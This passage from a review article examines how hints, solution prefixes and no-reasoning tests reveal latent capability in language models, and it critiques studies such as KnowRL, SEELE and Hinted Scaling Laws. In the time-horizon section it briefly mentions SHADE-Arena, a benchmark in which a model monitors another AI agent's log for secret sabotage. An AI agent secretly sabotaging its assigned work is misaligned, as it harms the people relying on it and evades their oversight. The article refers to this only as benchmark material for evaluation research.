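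A prefix can also contain most of a solution without stating the answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) divides traces at the word "Alternatively" and finds that the first part closely resembles the final conclusion. If the first few episodes often contain a complete first attempt, that would explain why short prefixes are enough, without assuming that they activate a latent capability. One way to check would be to give the same prefixes to a much weaker model. If it also succeeds, the prefix probably supplied most of the solution.

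### What the Full-Hint group contains

The Full-Hint group combines two very different results, since it includes problems that the instruct model solves only with the entire trace and problems that it never solves. The last episodes of a correct trace normally state the answer, so a model that needs the entire trace may only be able to copy it. If it still fails with the entire trace, it either could not use a worked solution or did not rely on it.

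The Full-Hint group probably also includes problems for which the search stopped before the end of the trace. Fan and colleagues stopped some searches early to keep the average at three to six attempts per problem. Every No-Hint problem takes one attempt and every Sparse-Hint problem at least two, which leaves an average of at most about 13 attempts for each Full-Hint problem. The traces in this group have a median length of nearly 15,000 tokens, and many probably contain more than 13 episodes, so the instruct model may never have seen most of the text.

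Fan and colleagues' example of a Full-Hint problem shows why the label needs care. The task is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator have a product of 20!. Eight primes divide 20!, and all copies of each must go to either the numerator or the denominator, or the fraction would simplify. That gives $2^8 = 256$ fractions, of which half are below 1, so the answer is 128. They describe this problem as beyond the instruct model's independent capability and keep the whole trace, which ends by stating the answer. But the solution takes only three sentences, and a model that failed a handful of single attempts might well have found it in a few more tries.

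The experimenter could separate these cases with little extra work by always testing the full trace, masking every statement of the final answer, and recording a success at $k = N$ separately from a search in which every attempt failed.

### General principles as hints

In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use hints that are much less likely to give the answer away. They sample solutions from DeepSeek-R1 until one is correct, then ask the model to list the general mathematical principles the solution depends on, which they call knowledge points. DeepSeek-R1 checks each knowledge point for numbers, names or intermediate results specific to the problem, and people rewrite any that contain them.

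One problem is to find how many square centimetres a painter can cover with a strip 6.5 millimetres wide and 25 metres long. Its knowledge points are the method for converting metric lengths, the rule that all lengths must be in the same unit before calculating an area, and the fact that a strip of constant width is a rectangle. None of them contains the answer, 1,625, but the last gives away a small part of the solution, which is how to picture the strip.

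Yu and colleagues tested the hints on OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with 256 attempts for each combination of knowledge points. The benchmarks in the table are eight sets of mathematics problems, and the training problems are a harder set that the researchers later used for reinforcement learning.

| Hints | Benchmark accuracy | Points per problem | Training problem accuracy | Points per problem |
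|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |
| All | 61.0% | 5.9 | 26.9% | 5.9 |
| Random selection | 61.2% | 2.5 | – | – |
| Best combination found | 63.9% | 2.6 | 33.5% | 3.6 |

Relevant principles chosen at random barely helped, and on the benchmarks the full list barely helped either. The right two or three principles helped more than all six, especially on hard problems. The model had 256 attempts both with and without hints, so extra attempts can't explain the improvement.

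Selection luck might explain some of it. For a problem that the model solves half the time, a success rate measured over 256 attempts has a standard error of about three percentage points. If eight combinations were equally good, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about four points on average. Retesting the chosen combinations with new attempts would remove this bias.

The rise from 22.4% to 33.5% is still the best evidence here for latent capability, because the model had to carry out the whole solution itself. The model probably knew most of the principles already but didn't see which ones applied until it was given a well-chosen list, so the rise doesn't show that it needed to be taught them. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a latent ability to carry out a solution than of a latent ability to find one.

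### A sharp jump and hints that interact

Yu and colleagues also showed the model growing portions of a written solution, from 0% to 90%, for a random sample of the training problems. On most of them, accuracy stayed roughly flat until a key segment appeared, then jumped and improved little afterward. They call this the critical-segment effect. The model stuck on the quartic in the earlier equation example would show the same jump. A jump could also come from a segment that leaves the model almost nothing to do, so researchers need to read the segment before concluding that the model lacked only an idea.

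Knowledge points may also depend on each other. For the same equation, one hint might be "call the inner root $y$" and another "write the equation as $x^2 = a - y$ with $y^2 = a + x$". Either hint alone conveys the idea, so removing one only shortens the prompt, but removing both loses the idea.

Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern among points that seemed harmless to remove one at a time. When they removed several together, accuracy was lower than the average for the separate removals in about 40% to 60% of cases. This is weak evidence for the paradox they claim, because if removing these points had no effect, sampling noise would put the joint result below that average about half the time. Their search over combinations scored higher than a rule that judged each point separately (63.9% against 62.7%), which is better evidence that the points interact, though the same selection luck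 could explain part of the difference.

They then trained the model with the selected hints on its harder problems. Its benchmark accuracy without hints rose from 60.5% to 70.1%, and hints raised it to 74.2%. JustRL, a comparable model trained without hints, scored 68.6%, so most of the improvement probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 1.8 points to KnowRL's gains.

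### Hints written by people

Strong current models also benefit from hints. For *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, where people post puzzles they already know the answers to, sometimes with hints. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles, 40 of which had hints, once with the hints and once without.

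| | GPT-6.1 Sol, with hints | GPT-6.1 Sol, without | Claude Opus 5.5, with hints | Claude Opus 5.5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with hints | 55.3% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Puzzles with two or more hints | 64.7% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 21.1% |
| Puzzles with no hints | 78.5% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

The last row is a control, since its prompts were the same in both runs. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but between 9 and 13 puzzles switched from right to wrong and a similar number switched the other way. At that rate, chance alone would typically change the total for 40 puzzles by about two. With hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved four more puzzles, which is a borderline result, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved six more, which is fairly convincing.

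Nearly all the benefit came from puzzles with at least two hints. A single hint made a difference of at most one puzzle for either model. This could mean that one hint is rarely enough, or that authors add more hints to puzzles that readers can't interpret. In the second case, a hint may clarify what the author meant, and a model that succeeds after reading it may have lacked information about the question rather than ability. This is more likely with riddles and ciphers than with mathematics problems, where the question is normally complete.

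### Useful and useless hints that look alike

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had small models write hints for themselves. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions on arithmetic, logic and sport. For each question a model got wrong, it received its own reasoning and the right answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that was not supposed to reveal the answer. A filter rejected hints that leaked the answer, and after three failed tries it masked the answer instead. The model then attempted the question again with the hint.

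With a hint, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. As a control, the researchers told the models that their previous answer was wrong and asked them to try again without a hint. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points, which suggests that retrying explains a large part of the gain, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same combinations of models and questions. The control overstates the benefit of retrying on the sport questions, because they have only two possible answers and telling a model that it was wrong reveals the right one. On the two sets of arithmetic questions, retrying raised accuracy by only about one point.

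Igitkhanian and Arakelyan then found that the hints that led to right answers had nearly the same main topics and keywords as those that didn't. Phrases such as "total cost" and "calculate total" appeared in both groups. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and the researchers found that many contained repetition or made-up continuations of the problem.

Useful and useless hints may differ in content even though their keywords overlap. "Divide the total cost by the number of cookies" and "divide the number of cookies by the total cost" share all their keywords, but only the first gives the price of a cookie. A better test would change one step of a successful hint at a time and measure how often the model still succeeds.

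## How success rises with the amount of help

If a model attempts a problem many times at each of several hint levels, its success rates form a curve. A sudden rise suggests that the model was missing one idea, while a gradual rise suggests that each extra piece of the solution saves it some work. Published curves show both shapes, but the sudden rises come from single problems and the gradual ones from averages over whole benchmarks.

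### Curves for single problems

SEELE, a training method that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, introduced, adds the first few steps of a worked solution to each training problem. Choosing how many steps to add requires a prediction of how often the model will succeed with each hint. For this, the researchers borrowed a formula from item response theory, which test designers use to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly:

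$$f(p) = b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(p+\mu)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the solution revealed, $b$ is the success rate from guessing, $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\mu$ reflects how capable the model is relative to the problem. With $b = 0$, $\mu = -0.6$ and $k = 20$, the model succeeds 12% of the time when it sees half the solution, 50% at six tenths and 88% at seven tenths. With $k = 5$ instead, the rise from 12% to 88% stretches from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 1$. The formula can therefore describe both sudden and gradual rises in success.

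Li and colleagues tested which shape occurs by having Qwen2.5-3B, a small model at an early stage of training, attempt each of 100 training problems 100 times at every hint length. Most curves were S-shaped. Success stayed near zero until the hint reached a critical point, then rose quickly to nearly 100%, much like the jump after a key segment in KnowRL. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the logistic formula explained 93% of the variation in success rates, compared with 69% for a straight line.

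Fitting the data better than a straight line is an easy test to pass, because a line can't level off at either end. The coarse hints are a bigger problem. The researchers asked another model to write each solution in five or fewer steps, so each curve has at most six points, and a rise that looks sudden may be gradual within one long step. The flat start is also partly due to selection, because the training set contains only problems that the larger Qwen2.5-7B failed on all eight attempts. The last step states the answer, so a model that succeeds with the full hint may just be copying.

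These curves still cast doubt on the suggestion by Fan and colleagues that longer hints often distract a model. With 100 attempts at each length, most of the SEELE curves rise and stay high, which is what we would expect if chance caused much of the fluctuation in *Hint Tuning*. But both results could be right, because a short worked solution contains fewer distractions than a reasoning trace.

### Why SEELE aims for 50% success

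Reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems that the model always or never solves. Li and colleagues derive a limit on how much one update can improve the training objective:

$$\text{improvement} \le \frac{a(1-a)}{2\beta},$$

where $a$ is the success rate and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the old model. The best update balances the gain in reward against this penalty, and the gain depends on how sensitive the success rate is to changes in the weights. A standard statistical result, the Cramér–Rao inequality, limits that sensitivity by the variance of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $a(1-a)$, which is largest at 50%. At a 10% success rate the limit is 36% of its maximum, and at 2% it is 8%.

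This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that training works best at a 50% success rate. But the experiments support that choice. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with target success rates from 25% to 75%, the model did best at 50% and gradually worse as the target moved away from 50% in either direction.

For each problem, SEELE uses 32 attempts in four rounds of eight. The first round initially reveals everything except the last step of the solution. After each round, a program fits the curve to the results so far and calculates the hint that should give 50% success. By the third and fourth rounds, the actual success rate was very close to 50%.

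The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six sets of mathematics problems. The middle column gives results for the same kind of reinforcement learning without hints.

| Model | Before training | Trained without hints | SEELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 24.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 30.4 | 42.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 26.3 | 31.8 | 42.7 |
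| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.0 | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| R1-7B | 49.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Training with hints added 10 points or more for three of the weaker models but only 1 point for the strongest. This makes sense, because a model that already solves many of its training problems needs hints less. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 was also higher after training with hints (69.6%) than without them (66.3%).

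The gains are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.1% with hints of random length, 33.1% when a straight line predicted the right length, and 34.2% with the logistic formula. Most of the benefit therefore came from having hints at all, and chance variation between training runs could easily produce a one-point difference.

### Curves for whole benchmarks

Developers often train a series of small models and use a fitted formula, called a scaling law, to predict how a larger one will perform. This fails on hard benchmarks when all the small models score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the small models varying amounts of help and using those scores to predict how a larger model will do without help.

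They control the hint level $H$ in three ways. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, so $H = 0.3$ means the first 30%. Masking shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words, so $H = 0.3$ leaves 30% of the words visible, scattered throughout. Logit mixing brings in a second model, the teacher, which has read the solution. At each token, a program adds the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the next-token probabilities:

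$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H z_{\text{teacher}}.$$

At $H = 0$ the small model works alone, and as $H$ grows the teacher takes over.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answers from the solutions. A search still found the answer's digits or words in 19 of 600 solutions to AIME problems, but usually as an intermediate value or part of another number, and only four solutions stated the answer. Leaked answers therefore can't explain much of the rise in success here.

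Their main series is Delphi, a set of open base models trained at 12 levels of compute, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. They tested Delphi on GSM8K, and 22 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families on AIME problems and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

In every family, average accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. One formula describes the effect of help and model size together:

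$$L(C,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; L_0 + (A-L_0)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$C$ is the logarithm of training compute or of the number of model parameters, $A$ is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and $F$ is a floor that keeps predicted accuracy flat for weak models. With truncation and masking, the formula's predictions differed from the measured accuracies by about 3 percentage points on average. Fitting a separate curve for every model and hint level reduced the error to just under 2 points, but needed between 42 and 102 fitted parameters per family instead of six.

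### Trading help for scale

Help and scale add together inside the formula, so accuracy stays the same as long as $\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H$ does. Raising $H$ by one unit therefore raises accuracy as much as raising $C$ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$ units. This ratio is the exchange rate between help and scale. If $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 8$ and $C$ counts powers of ten in compute, revealing another quarter of the solution raises accuracy as much as using ten times the training compute.

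The measurements roughly fit a constant exchange rate, except near zero accuracy, where the Delphi results depart from it most. Without hints, Delphi models trained with less than $10^{22}$ operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems. When masking left half the words visible, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%.

To forecast a large model's unaided accuracy, the researchers fit the formula to the smallest models' results at all hint levels, then set $H$ to zero. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. The improvement was greatest when the small models' own scores contained almost no information. For example, the standard law used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict a score of nearly 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast using hints was off by 3 points.

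The 4.3-point figure comes from averaging the truncation and masking forecasts. On Delphi, when the forecast covered more than a tenfold increase in compute, masking alone substantially underpredicted and truncation alone overpredicted, so the average is good partly because the errors cancel. Logit mixing did well without averaging. Using only models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, it forecast the largest model's 25.9% accuracy to within 3 points, while the standard law's forecast was 13 points too low.

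### Why the opening of a solution helps so little

Under masking, accuracy climbed steadily across the whole range of hint levels. Under truncation, it barely moved until the model had seen most of the solution. A likely reason is that every hidden step is another chance to fail. If a solution has $n$ equally hard steps and the model gets each right with probability $r$, its success rate with a fraction $H$ revealed is

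$$r^{\,n(1-H)}.$$

For a ten-step solution with $r = 0.5$, the model succeeds 0.1% of the time with no hint, 3% with half the solution, 25% with eight tenths and 50% with nine tenths. Masking reveals words from every part of the solution, so even a low hint level can expose a number from near the end.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Delphi models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% even when they were shown a solution truncated just before the answer. They apparently couldn't use the text, which is a different weakness from failing to produce it.

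The same calculation shows that a late jump in success on a single problem doesn't have to mean that the model was missing one idea. With five steps and $r = 0.2$, success rises from 0.03% with no hint to 4% after three steps, 20% after four and 100% after five, even though all the steps are equally hard. A curve that reaches nearly 100% well before the last step and stays there would be stronger evidence for a key idea, because the remaining steps must then be easy for the model.

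A hint that describes the idea behind a solution can raise success with much less help than one that reveals the opening lines. In Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a model that handles images and text made four attempts at each of about 8,000 problems at every hint level. Its success rate was about 41% without a hint and 63% with a hint about the central concept. More specific hints, up to the first concrete step, raised it only to 72%, and the full solution raised it to 99%. Some of the gain from the concept hint may come from correcting how the model interpreted the image, since the hint could point to a key feature.

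Success rates also varied widely between problems. The number of correct attempts out of four had a standard deviation of 1.18 without a hint and 1.43 with the concept hint. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, the problems' true success rates still have a spread of about 19 percentage points without a hint and 30 with the concept hint. So the concept hint must have helped much more on some problems than on others.

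### Different problems, same average

In one hypothetical set of ten problems, a model goes from always failing to always succeeding on each problem at a particular hint level. That level is 0.05 for the first problem, 0.15 for the second, and so on up to 0.95. In another hypothetical set of ten, the success rate on every problem equals the hint level.

| Hint level | Problems that switch | Problems that improve steadily | Average of either set |
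|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 always solved, 8 never | each solved in 20% of attempts | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 always solved, 5 never | each solved in 50% of attempts | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8 always solved, 2 never | each solved in 80% of attempts | 80% |

The averages are identical at hint levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1, and never differ by more than five percentage points in between. So a smooth benchmark curve doesn't show that individual problems improve gradually. If every problem switches, the benchmark curve is just the share of problems that have switched by each hint level. That curve is S-shaped, like the formula in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, when most switching points lie near the middle. The steep curves from SEELE are therefore compatible with the smooth benchmark curves.

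If a benchmark contained two separate kinds of problem, one needing little help and the other needing nearly the whole solution, the average success rate would have a flat stretch in the middle as help increased. A curve without a flat stretch could still come from two overlapping groups, just as a distribution of lengths without separate peaks could.

Looking at the problems one by one would show whether each switches abruptly from failure to success or improves steadily. With ten attempts per problem at a hint level of 0.5, the switching problems would all score 0 or 10, while about nine in ten of the steadily improving ones would score between 3 and 7. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues made ten attempts per problem at each hint level, but each attempt used one of ten different solutions. If the switching point differs between solutions, a problem that switches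 sharply for each solution would still appear to improve gradually. Using the same solution for every attempt at a problem would avoid this.

Averaging can also change the shape of a curve when a model makes repeated attempts without hints. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The benchmark average improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems with extremely low success rates account for most of the remaining failures.

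Training runs can split into groups in the same way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that models trained identically except for the random seed can fall into two groups, one that performs well on a task and one that performs badly. As scale increases, the chance of landing in the better group changes gradually. The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly even if hardly any run scores near it. The Delphi figures average three runs for most sizes, so averaging could smooth them too.

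### What a near-zero score means

If a small model's results with help predict a larger model's score, the small model may have partial ability that its near-zero score without help doesn't show. Or the forecasts might work only because supplying information has a regular effect on any model.

A control experiment in *Hinted Scaling Laws* is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. In it, a program replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a fraction $H$ of attempts, so a model with unaided accuracy $a$ scores $H + (1-H)a$. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, but every model that scores zero unaided has the same curve, so the hinted scores can't improve the forecast. Truncation and masking do improve it, so the scores they produce must reflect real differences between the small models.

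These differences appear even among models that are almost indistinguishable without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested seven models that got between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME attempts right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the lowest scores are no better than the 0.1% expected from random guessing. They needed 4,096 attempts per problem to establish the models' true order. When the number of attempts was small, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five unaided ones.

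Hints can reveal the small model's skill at single steps, and that skill may predict how a larger model will do. But it doesn't mean that the small model could solve the whole problem, since perhaps only the larger model can chain the steps reliably.

An accurate forecast is also not enough to establish latent capability. Logit mixing gave the best Delphi forecasts, but success under it is poor evidence of what the small model can do, because it relies on a teacher that has already read the solution and can override the small model. At moderate to high hint levels, accuracy improved when the researchers removed the small model's contribution. With Qwen2.5 models on AIME, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level because the teacher could override them more easily. When the teacher and the evaluated model preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice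 ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with a larger one.

One way to separate ability from supplied information is to measure how surprising the hint is to the model. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, have a model ask multiple-choice questions and assign a probability to each option. A guide who knows the solution picks the option that leads toward it. If the model gave that option probability $p$, the help costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Choosing one of eight equally likely approaches costs 3 bits. The researchers prove that

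$$\Pr(\text{success without the guide}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right],$$

where $K$ is the total cost, including an extra charge if the judge doesn't always accept the final answer. The reason is that the model could pick the same options by chance. If it always succeeds after 3 bits of help, it must succeed at least one time in eight when it picks for itself.

The theorem also implies that if a model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts unaided but always succeeds with guidance, the guidance must average about 10 bits or more. The same reasoning applies to ordinary written hints only if the model treats a hint it wrote itself like one it was given. The number of bits also depends on the form of the help. Wen and colleagues tested whether models could come up with the central ideas of 87 recent research papers. Guiding one model, GLM 5.3, to the idea took a median of 102 bits,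 while spelling out a summary of the idea word for word took 1,147. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed about 70 bits, which guarantees an unaided success rate of at least about one in $10^{21}$. The true rate could be much higher, but a guarantee that small has no practical value.

A near-zero score can also come from a missing skill mostly unrelated to the problem. Base models score almost nothing as programming agents because they can't reliably issue commands in the required format. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, replayed a stronger model's successful attempt until just before the edit that made the software's tests pass, then gave each of ten base models 16 chances to finish. The models' ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Ranking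 the base models by HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, gave a correlation of −0.394.

This is good evidence that the base models differed in programming ability even though their scores were near zero. But the replayed attempt also contained the stronger model's search for the fault. A base model that succeeds from there can write the repair, but may still be unable to find the fault itself.

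## What models can solve without written reasoning

Researchers can also test which problems a model can solve directly by having it answer without written reasoning. These tests tend to underestimate ability, because a reasoning model isn't used to answering instantly and may fail for that reason alone.

### Stopping a model from writing

An empty reasoning trace doesn't show that a model solved a problem without written reasoning, because the model can write its reasoning in the answer instead, as Tu and colleagues' trained model did. A token limit like the one Srivastava and colleagues used shortens the written reasoning but doesn't remove it.

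*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses a stricter method. The prompt includes ten example problems with only their answers, and for Claude models the response already begins with "Answer:", so the model has to give its answer next. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right this way and 91% with 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

Greenblatt assembled a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the answers to the usual ones. Without reasoning, it scored 80% to 90% on past AIME papers and two other well-known sets, and its success was unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, as happened on the new set.

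### A horizon in minutes and in tokens

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). Each benchmark had its own prompt telling the model not to reason, and restrictions on the output format kept models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

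The researchers measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had real times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples of human times. The second is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in a successful attempt. O3-mini made eight attempts at each question, and the researchers dropped questions it never solved.

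The token measure is close to the needed length discussed earlier, but it is biased. If o3-mini solves an easy question eight times and a hard one once, the measure uses the shortest of eight successful traces for the easy question and the only successful trace for the hard one. The hard question will therefore tend to get a higher number even if its successful traces are typically no longer than the easy question's.

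For each model, Ward and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of difficulty. It can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^a},$$

where $P$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time or token count, and $a$ sets how steeply success falls. The horizon $h$ is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes of human time, or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Even o3-mini's shortest successful trace may contain text that the answer didn't need, so GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily perform 1,500 tokens' worth of steps in its layers.

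The time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). The second interval is narrower partly because it leaves out errors in the token measure. For comparison, the evaluation group METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from what models write.

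### Good at one minute and one hour, poor at five minutes

One reader noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people less than a minute or about an hour, but badly on five-minute tasks. The fitted curve can't show this because it can only fall as tasks get longer. Another reader pointed out that nearly all the tasks longer than half an hour in the main set came from SHADE-Arena, where the model reads a log of another AI agent's work and judges whether the agent was secretly sabotaging it.

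The researchers replied that the full suite contains many more long tasks, and that including them changes the trend only slightly. Leaving out any single benchmark didn't change their conclusions about the doubling time either. They had also calculated their intervals by resampling the benchmarks thousands of times.

This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't explain the dip. Resampling only draws on the benchmarks already in the set, so it can't show how a model would do on other kinds of hour-long task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up with most of the same benchmarks, gives an interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's horizon, so the 3-minute figure is very uncertain.

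The mix of benchmarks most likely causes the dip. Monitoring probably takes people an hour because the log is long, but a model can process the whole log in parallel. A five-minute puzzle may be only a few lines long but require many steps that depend on each other. The follow-up estimated a separate horizon on each benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, and the horizons differ enormously.

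| Benchmark | Astra's accuracy | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7–25 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds–2.1 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3–1.7 minutes |
| Greenblatt's competition problems | 77% | 24 minutes | 17–41 minutes |
| SHADE-Arena, agent's actions only | 54% | 2.6 hours | 1.7–4.8 hours |

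If most five-minute tasks are puzzles and most hour-long tasks are monitoring, a model will do worse on the five-minute tasks, even if within each benchmark its success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual knowledge, and a person may need a long time to work out something that a model remembers. Recall explains less of the pattern for monitoring questions, which can't be answered from memory in this way because the evidence is in the log.

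Errors in the human times could also contribute to the dip. Random errors would flatten the curve, so a dip would require errors in one direction, such as times that are much too long for the monitoring questions. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, close to the original figure, but the interval ran from 166 to 1,883 days, which is too wide to be reassuring. A better test would use benchmarks that each include both short and long tasks, as the follow-up also recommends.

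### Why GPT-6 Astra has no clear horizon

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The usual fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but its slope, $a$, was only about 0.28. At that slope, human time has to increase 19-fold for Astra's success rate to fall from 60% to 40%, so human time hardly predicts whether Astra will succeed.

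The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes. It seems reasonable to assume that Astra would fail a 96-hour puzzle without written reasoning, but the result depends heavily on which benchmarks they imagine. With other choices for the number of benchmarks and the length of the tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

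The improvement varied widely by benchmark. Without written reasoning, Astra correctly answered 97% of GSM1k's school arithmetic questions, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. The two models had different prompts, and Astra's helped it answer without reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

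### Facts that lead to other facts

Reasoning steps are easier to count in multi-hop questions. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models often failed such questions despite knowing both facts.

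A model can answer correctly without taking both steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes shortcuts in which a model links the start of a question directly to its answer because the two are associated in its training data. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tried to exclude these shortcuts by chaining unrelated facts, such as an age at death and a Nobel prize year. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided steps that are almost automatic, such as going from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson.

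Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason, so missing facts rarely caused its failures without reasoning. The table shows accuracy without reasoning for the two strongest models. "Filler" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
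| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each response, allowed at most 20 tokens and counted as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

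Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper fall than a constant risk of error per hop would produce. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions was 57% of its accuracy on two-hop questions. The same proportional drop from three hops to four would have left it at about 19%, well above chance. The model may run out of layers for the next step, but the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of fact, which could contribute to the drop.

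### One more step after a sum

Greenblatt's addition questions separate the number of facts from the number of steps in sequence. A model can look up two numbers in parallel and then add them. When the question asked for the sum of two such numbers, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. When it asked for the element whose atomic number is that sum, accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7% for Opus 4.5.

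The extra step is trivial on its own. If it failed independently of the other steps and as rarely as the single hops did, Opus 4.5 would still have scored about 85%. The harder questions did not include atomic numbers among the facts to be added, but this probably matters little, since questions with atomic numbers were about as difficult as the rest.

One possible reason is that the model doesn't finish computing the sum until a late layer, while the names of the elements are stored in earlier layers. Another is that the model may have only a rough sum partway through its layers. When Gemini 3 Pro added six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the right total, though the median total was 288. An approximate total isn't enough to find an element, because being off by one gives a different element.

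Opus 4.5 did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt gave it a table for every hop, so it only had to match entries, not recall facts. With the question and tables repeated, it was perfect on two and three hops and more than 75% accurate on four. The model can therefore handle two or three dependent steps. Recalling a stored fact in the middle of the chain seems to be much harder than reading it from the prompt.

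### Removing one hop at a time

In a 2026 blog post, Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any response. In one series of prompts, the model must identify a city from a clue, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The table shows how accuracy changes as the clue to the city becomes less direct.

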